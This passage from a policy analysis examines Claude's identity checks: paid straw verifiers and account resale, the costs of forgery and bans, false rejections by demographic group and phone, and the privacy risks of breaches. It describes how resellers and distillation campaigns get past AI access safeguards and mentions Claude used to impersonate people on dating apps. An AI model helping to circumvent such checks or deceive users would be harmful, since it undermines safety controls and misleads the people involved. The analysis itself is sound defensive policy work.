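Anthropic can require identification when it detects signs of resale or use from an unsupported country, and it bans accounts that fail the check. This should work well against accounts opened in bulk by software, because they have no real person to identify. A reseller can get past it by finding a real person to complete the check for each account.

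### People paid to pass the check

Reports of such recruitment are plausible, but the evidence for them is limited. Qian describes agents who travel to poorer countries in Africa and Latin America to find people willing to be verified, and says this account is based on informal conversations and desk research.

In November 2026, a post on the Chinese social network RedNote attracted much more attention. The poster claimed to have ridden a motorcycle 1,500 kilometres from Bali to Sumatra, paying villagers in cash to verify Claude accounts for resale. Antipov (2026), in *Паспортный контроль Claude породил странный бизнес*, repeats this claim from the Indonesian outlet Tirto.id and notes that nobody has independently confirmed any completed sale connected with it. Bhyllabus l'énigme, in the blog post *Promo Saham Gratis, Jasa KYC Claude, dan Risiko Identitas Warga Desa* (2026), also found no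 confirmation from Anthropic or the police and advised readers to treat the pictures as claims, not proof.

The advertisements are better documented. According to Antipov, the Hong Kong outlet HK01 found accounts in Indonesians' names on sale for 350 to 2,400 yuan, or about $50 to $340 at seven yuan to the dollar. The price depended on the subscription, so only part of it paid for the verified identity. Sellers did not guarantee that an account would keep working. An advertisement doesn't prove that the seller has an account to deliver, or that a real Indonesian agreed to open it.

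A similar trade has reportedly appeared in Russia, where Anthropic does not offer Claude either. Antipov's *Российский IT спасают мигранты со строек. Без них Claude не открывается* (2026) describes middlemen who charge clients 4,000 to 5,000 roubles ($50 to $63 at 80 roubles to the dollar) for the check alone, which a migrant worker from Tajikistan, Kyrgyzstan or Uzbekistan passes for them. Nobody knows how many clients have paid, or how much of the fee the workers receive. Life.ru's *В России появился теневой бизнес на подтверждении аккаунтов Claude* (2026) traces the story to Baza, a Telegram channel, so the Russian reports may all rest on one source. Even after an account passes the check, Anthropic can still ban it for being used in Russia.

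Anthropic has documented a company hiring real people where a fake would fail, though not for identity checks. The Chinese company ran dating apps on which about three in four profiles were Claude posing as a person. It hired people for the live video calls that Claude could not make, to convince users that the apps were authentic.

People who lend their faces take on risks they may not have been told about. Qian warns that recruiters can reuse the same images to open fraudulent bank accounts. If someone misuses the AI account, investigators who trace the verified name will find a villager or a building worker instead of the person who used it.

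### How recruitment changes the value of forgery detection

An attacker who can hire a straw account holder for a price s has no reason to spend more than s on forgery. The cost of getting in is therefore the lower of c/p and s, where c is again the price of an attempt and p is its chance of success. The table assumes that a forgery costs $15 and that a straw account costs $50, near the bottom of the reported prices.

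| Forgeries that pass (p) | Cost by forgery alone | Cost if a straw account is available |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | $30 | $30 |
| 10% | $150 | $50 |
| 2% | $750 | $50 |
| 0.1% | $15,000 | $50 |

Reducing the share of forgeries that pass the check from 2% to 0.1% makes forgery 20 times as expensive but leaves the attacker's cost at $50. On these numbers, better forgery detection stops raising the attacker's cost once it catches 70% of attempts, which most of the products tested earlier can do. If each forgery cost $1.50, that threshold would be 97%.

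The $50 figure is uncertain. If only one seller in four delivered a working account, the real cost would be $200, and better forgery detection would matter for longer. But the conclusion would be much the same even at $500. Past a certain point, better detection changes which kind of false account people buy and how much they pay, but accounts are still for sale.

That holds for one account but is less true of 25,000. At $50 each, straw accounts on the scale of the Alibaba campaign would cost $1.25 million before any replacements. A large company can easily afford this, but as with personhood credentials, finding that many willing people is harder than paying them. If Anthropic checked every user, large campaigns would probably have to shrink or rely more on stolen keys, though the checks would hardly affect someone buying a single account.

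### Price, exposure and bans

Defenders of identity checks can concede all this and still argue that a control doesn't have to stop everyone to be useful. A student who wants help with homework may not pay a stranger $50 for an account that could disappear next week. The University of Georgia's *How People in China Keep Outsmarting Anthropic’s Geolocation Restrictions* reports that users in China often complain of losing Claude accounts without warning, despite their precautions.

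The low prices in the resale market weaken this answer, since many customers pay less than they would with lawful access. But these customers cannot be sure which model is answering, and a stranger may keep everything they write. A programmer may accept that, but someone planning a crime would be giving an unknown middleman a written record of the plan.

Defenders also argue that one ban can cut off many users when a reseller serves them through the same account, but the reseller can afford to replace it. If a $50 account lasts a week, replacing it each time costs about $217 a month, or roughly $7 each for 30 customers. Anthropic now tries to identify the organisation behind a group of accounts and remove them together, which should cost the reseller more. Even this may only interrupt the traffic, as Alibaba's second group of accounts shows.

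Exposure may deter companies more than bans do. Anthropic used technical records of requests to trace some of the accounts in the February disclosure to particular DeepSeek researchers, and to match others with the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. It therefore learned who the users were without a truthful identity check. In April a House committee approved a bill to publish a list of those responsible for such campaigns and authorise sanctions against them, according to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* (2026). Osmonbekov (2026) noted in June that American export controls did not cover unauthorised distillation.

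### A single determined attacker

Resale and distillation both require a large volume of requests, which makes them detectable. Anthropic recognised the February campaigns from tens of thousands of similar prompts sent through hundreds of coordinated accounts. But someone planning a single cyberattack may need only one account for an afternoon, and its traffic might not look unusual.

Raising the price of an account from $50 to $500 would deter many programmers in Shanghai but hardly anyone who expects to extort a million dollars from a company. Such an attacker has more reason to fear exposure than a higher price, because a seller or recruit could identify him.

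Attackers who steal access don't have to pay for it or recruit anyone. Anthropic reports that suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, an extortion group, broke into a business and took its API keys for AI companies' services. They used one key for about three weeks in attacks on other organisations. The key belonged to a genuine customer, so no check at sign-up could have prevented this. Restricting the key to approved network addresses, as OpenAI does by default for GPT-6 Cyber, would have made it much harder to use elsewhere.

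The model's safeguards matter more here than the name on the account. Zhipu had plenty of accounts when it tried to extract hacking skills from Fable 5, but Anthropic reports that the model's safeguards spoiled the results. Zhipu's staff gave up and turned to Opus 4.6 and another American company's model, whose safeguards they considered weaker. Anthropic saw no attempts against its Mythos models, which only approved organisations can use. This is Anthropic's assessment of its own products, but it supports limiting the most dangerous abilities to a short list of customers and assuming that anyone can get an ordinary account.

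### What money mules show

A money mule lets a criminal move money through their bank account, sometimes for a fee and sometimes after answering a fake job advertisement. Banks verify nearly all their customers and still have mules, because a mule's documents and face are genuine. So banks also monitor how an account is used after it opens. If a student's account receives $9,000 and the money goes abroad within the hour, that is suspicious even if the student's identity has been verified.

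A similar trade exists in verified accounts at cryptocurrency exchanges. According to MEXC, one such exchange, a 2023 report by the security company CertiK found more than 500,000 participants in over 20 underground markets for these accounts, mostly in South-East Asia. Another company, ZeroFox, counted more than a million posts in a year offering such accounts for $150 to $500 each. Reporters from CoinDesk bought several and found a real person's name, address and date of birth attached to each. These figures are old and second-hand, and not everyone in an online group is a seller. They still suggest that years of identity checks made verified accounts worth buying but did not stop people from selling them.

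Banks also have advantages that AI companies lack. A criminal has to move the money out of the mule's account, and that transfer identifies the next account in the chain, whereas someone who misuses a model can just keep the answer. Since October 2024, British rules have made the bank that receives a fraudulent payment share the cost of refunding many victims, which gives it a reason to look for mules. An AI company doesn't have to refund anyone when a customer lends out an account, and it still collects the subscription fee.

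The law can also deter money mules, who risk prosecution for money laundering and may struggle to open another bank account. A villager in Sumatra who lends their face to verify a Claude account breaks Anthropic's terms but may not break any local law, and a ban would have little effect on someone who never wanted to use the service.

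## What identity checks cost legitimate users

Legitimate customers have to pass the same checks that a reseller can get around for about $50. Some fail even though everything they submit is genuine, and others have no document to photograph. Those who pass leave a copy of their ID, and often an image of their face, with a company. Critics doubt that the checks stop enough misuse to justify these burdens.

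In comments on NIST's draft guidelines, the US privacy group EPIC described the effects of agencies using ID.me, a verification company, to check applicants for government benefits. People without a camera phone or reliable internet could not get benefits when they most needed them, and applicants the software could not verify had to queue for a human referee. Losing access to an AI model is usually less serious than losing benefits, though it can stop a programmer's paid work.

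In *Anthropic’s Claude Rolls Out End-User Identity Verification*, the consultancy Forrester expects the checks to deter some attackers and make users easier to track. It also expects some customers to switch to companies that don't ask for ID, or to run their own models. Forrester sees little reason to verify someone who wants a summary of a sports team's strategy, since search engines don't require a passport. Anthropic replies that it checks identity only for a few uses, collects the minimum information it needs, and lets people retry and appeal.

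### Genuine users who fail

The most realistic test of complete checks comes from the General Services Administration, a US agency that runs shared services for the government. *A large-scale study of performance and equity of commercial remote identity verification* (Fatima, Schuckers and colleagues, 2024) covers 3,991 people who photographed their IDs and faces at home, on their own phones, for five commercial products. The best product wrongly rejected 10.5% of them, three others wrongly rejected between 14.3% and 15.8%, and the worst wrongly rejected 53.1%.

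These rates may overstate how many people a company would end up turning away, because participants never learned whether they had passed and so had no reason to try again. But the study also left out everyone who gave up before finishing all five checks, who may have found the technology hardest to use. It did not measure how many forgeries the products caught.

Homeland Security's tests of separate components gave similar results. Biometric Update's *Remote selfie verification challenges raise questions about US fraud reduction plans* reports that only 5% of the more than 3,000 product combinations the department examined correctly verified at least 90% of legitimate users. If a document check, a face match and a liveness test fail independently, each must accept about 96.5% of genuine users for 90% to pass all three. In the department's later trial, three of the 16 face-matching systems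 rejected more than half of genuine users, according to Biometric Update.

Arun Vemury, who directs the department's biometrics centre, warned that genuine users may abandon a difficult check. A company that treats every failed or abandoned attempt as fraud will then overestimate how much fraud it has stopped.

### Age, skin tone and phones

One of the five products in the General Services Administration study rejected 15.8% of participants overall, but more than 21.3% of Black participants and of those with the darkest skin. Another rejected Asian American and Pacific Islander participants less often than others. Fatima and colleagues found no significant differences between groups for the most accurate product. But the darkest-skinned group had only 576 participants, so the study could have missed moderate differences. Three more products came close to the limit for that group.

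Homeland Security found a clearer gap by age, with active liveness systems failing 9% of genuine users aged 18 to 45 and 20% of those aged 46 and over, according to Biometric Update. Biometric Update's *Idemia liveness detection tops DHS evaluation* adds that older users did significantly worse in 10 of 12 combinations of system and phone, but that the department found no consistent gap by gender, race or skin tone. Among 15 passive systems, one or two showed a significant difference for each demographic group. Biometric Update's *DHS selfie biometrics evaluation for remote IDV shows range in performance* reports that the better face matchers performed consistently across phones and demographic groups. Unequal rejection by skin tone therefore seems to depend heavily on the product, so a company can avoid much of it by testing before it buys.

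Lighting and phones are harder for a company to control. In *Robustness of Presentation Attack Detection in Remote Identity Validation Scenarios*, Howard, Plesh and colleagues (2026) tested nine commercial passive liveness products on 634 volunteers with three phones. The vendors had set their products to reject 1% of genuine users. The table shows how many products rejected fewer than 3% of genuine users on every phone, and a statistical model's predictions for a typical product.

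| How volunteers took the selfie | Products below 3% | Predicted rejection rate |
|---|---|---|
| Office light, with staff help | 7 of 9 | 1.4% |
| Office light, automatic capture | 4 of 9 | 2.8% |
| Low light, with staff help | 1 of 9 | 5.4% |

In low light, one identity-check product rejected 66% of genuine users on an iPhone 14 and 4% of them on a Samsung Galaxy S22. In office light, it rejected almost no genuine users on either phone. All three phones in the test were fairly recent, so the results may understate the difficulties that people with old or cheap phones face.

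### What tighter thresholds do

Raising the score needed to pass catches better forgeries but also rejects more genuine applicants. In Homeland Security's latest liveness trial, eight of the 12 passive systems kept wrongful rejections within the department's limit, but only one also stopped enough attacks, according to Biometric Update.

Even a small increase in the false rejection rate affects many people. If a company checks 10 million genuine users, raising the rate from 1% to 4% increases the number it turns away from 100,000 to 400,000. Howard and colleagues' results suggest that poor lighting alone can raise the rate by about this much.

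The benefit to the company of a stricter threshold depends on how many forgers apply. Suppose the stricter threshold lets through 1% of forgeries instead of 5%.

| Forged applications | Extra forgeries stopped | Extra genuine users rejected for each one |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 400 | 750 |
| 250,000 | 10,000 | 30 |
| 1 million | 40,000 | 7.5 |

The share of forgeries in the middle row is close to the 2.5% of documents that Entrust identified as fraudulent. If a wrongful rejection costs a user $20 in time and lost work, genuine users together lose $600 for each extra forgery stopped, and the forger may still get in by buying a straw account for $50. Stopping the forgery isn't worth that loss for an ordinary chatbot account, but it could be for a model that can break into well-protected systems.

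Anthropic says retaking the photo in better light or trying a different ID resolves most failures. If the 4% failure rate were due to chance, a second attempt would reduce the 400,000 rejections to 16,000. But if half of those 400,000 people always fail, because of their phone or the design of their ID, about 204,000 would still be rejected after the second attempt. Each retry also gives forgers another chance to pass.

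### People without an acceptable document

Better software cannot help people who have no identity document to photograph. The World Bank's *Global progress in identification* estimates that more than 800 million people, about one in ten, have no official proof of identity, down from 850 million in 2021 and just over a billion in 2017. More than half are children whose births were never registered, which leaves fewer than about 400 million adults.

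Most adults in most regions now have an ID, but in Sub-Saharan Africa about one in five adults does not. In Niger, men are 20 percentage points more likely than women to have one. In the World Bank's *Global Dataset*, adults without ID in low-income countries most often said they lacked it because of the documents they would have to produce (46%), the distance to a registration office (44%) and the cost (40%).

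Many of these people also lack the internet access or money to use the most capable models, so identity checks are often not their only barrier. That may change as AI services become cheaper. About 41% of adults without ID in many developing countries already say they cannot buy a SIM card, so a strict ID requirement for AI accounts would add to an existing disadvantage.

A larger group has ID that a particular company won't accept. Anthropic refuses expired or damaged documents and temporary paper IDs, which may be all someone has while waiting for a replacement licence. An in-person alternative would help some of these people, but only those who live near an office.

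### Russian and Chinese passports

A user can also lose an account after submitting a valid passport. Meduza's *Claude users say their accounts were banned after verification* (2026) describes complaints in October from Russian citizens. One lived on a four-year visa in New Zealand, where Anthropic offers Claude. He said Anthropic suspended his account without explanation as soon as he uploaded his Russian passport. He used Claude Code for work and had paid for his subscription two days earlier. Users in Georgia and Armenia reported similar bans.

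When Meduza published its article, Anthropic had not commented on the complaints or confirmed that nationality was the cause of the bans. The user in Georgia posted a letter, apparently from Anthropic, that gave a "large number of signals" associated with the account as the reason. Tech Times UK's *Some Claude Users Face ID Checks and Selfie Scans* (2026) notes that nobody has independently established that the letter is authentic or that nationality alone led to the bans.

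Many of these accounts may already have been under suspicion, which could also explain the bans. Anthropic asks only some users for ID, and signs of a breach are one reason it asks. Users who kept their accounts also have less reason to post about the check. However, several users reported being banned immediately after they uploaded their passport, which suggests that the document at least contributed.

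According to Meduza's *Russian media outlets are reporting a 'new' Claude AI ban* (2026), Anthropic's written rules exclude people who are physically in an unsupported country, such as Russia or China, and companies registered there. They also exclude those companies' employees abroad, and foreign companies in which people or organisations from unsupported countries hold a controlling stake. The rule on employees had been in force since the previous year when Russian media presented it as new in November.

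Anthropic can't answer any of these questions from a passport. The man in New Zealand could have been eligible or working remotely for a Moscow company, and his passport would have been the same. To apply its rules accurately, Anthropic would need evidence such as a visa, a lease or an employment contract, and so would have to collect much more information about honest users. Relying on citizenship instead is easier but penalises emigrants, some of whom may have left because they opposed their government.

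Chinese passport holders have reported mixed results with Anthropic's identity checks. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Makes Location and Ownership Key to Claude Access* describes one user who passed a check on 31 October but lost the account after a second review on 12 November, while others kept their access. Some complained that they could not change their selected document type or that support pages kept redirecting them. As of 12 November, Anthropic had not published how many checks it had run or how many accounts it had closed, so outsiders cannot calculate how often it bans eligible users.

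The ownership rule matters most to Chinese founders abroad. A founder who moves to Singapore may still be ineligible if investors in Beijing control the company, even if every employee works in Singapore. The clearest published case, however, concerns a founder in China. The Information reported in April 2026 that the co-founder of a Beijing start-up had lost access to Claude Code soon after Anthropic announced its ID policy, though he did not know whether the policy was the reason. Within days he switched to OpenAI's Codex, although OpenAI's rules also excluded him.

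Anthropic can reply that evasion is common. Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Reportedly Moves Tightens Rules After Chinese Firms Bypass Claude Ban* cites allegations that companies including ByteDance used foreign subsidiaries and other workarounds. TMTPost's *Claude封号简史* (2026), a Chinese history of Claude bans, quotes Anthropic's share prospectus, which attributes 5% to 7% of revenue in the first nine months of 2026 to customers the company later found had broken its rules. On revenue of about $33 billion, that is $1.65 billion to $2.31 billion. Anthropic is giving up substantial income, but the figure covers every kind of violation and relies on the company's own judgement of who broke the rules. TMTPost also describes an adult in mainland China whom Anthropic banned for being under 18. He was already ineligible because of where he lived, but the same mistake could happen to an adult in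 a supported country.

### Who keeps the images

Anthropic decides how long Persona keeps users' IDs and selfies and what it may do with them. Its help page doesn't give a retention period and refers users to the privacy policy. The company says it doesn't train models on the images or share them for marketing, but it will disclose them in response to valid legal demands. This worries critics because an AI account can contain medical questions, legal problems and political opinions, and once a company has verified the account holder, a court order can link all of it to the person's legal name.

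Companies can delete images quickly. The General Services Administration required the vendors in its study to erase all data from their systems within 24 hours of each transaction. But several of the safeguards described earlier depend on keeping some of that data. Staff need the original image to review an appeal, and software needs it to check a returning user's face.

Breaches at other companies show the risk of collecting identity documents. Discord, a chat service, said in October 2025 that attackers had compromised a customer-service contractor and might have obtained ID photographs of about 70,000 users. Many had sent them to appeal decisions about their age, so the process for correcting mistaken checks had created another store of IDs for attackers to target. In July 2025, attackers took about 72,000 images from Tea, a dating-safety app, including some 13,000 selfies and IDs that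 women had submitted for verification. 404 Media reported in 2024 that AU10TIX had left administrative login details exposed online for more than a year, which could have given outsiders access to customers' identity documents.

### How leaked images weaken later checks

A stolen verification file is more useful to a forger than an invented identity because the document is real, the details match official records, and the selfie shows the right face. An attempt is therefore more likely to succeed, and it may also cost less. Persona reported in 2025 that a package of genuine images cost $12. If such a package passed 10% of the time, each success would cost $120, compared with $750 for the $15 forgery in the earlier example.

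Wider checking creates more places from which such files can leak, and a victim cannot replace their face as they would a passport. If each company has a 2% chance of a breach each year and breaches are independent, a person who verifies with 20 companies has a 33% chance each year that at least one leaks their images. Using a single verification company for all 20 would reduce the number of copies, but one breach could then expose everyone.

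It is unknown how much images leaked by verification companies add to fraud, because criminals also get genuine images by tricking or paying people, and public fraud figures do not separate the two sources. A still selfie is also less useful than a video for passing a check that asks the user to move. The risk is greatest where a company accepts a photograph of a document, because a copy works nearly as well as the original. A signed mobile licence held on a locked phone would leave a thief with much less to reuse.
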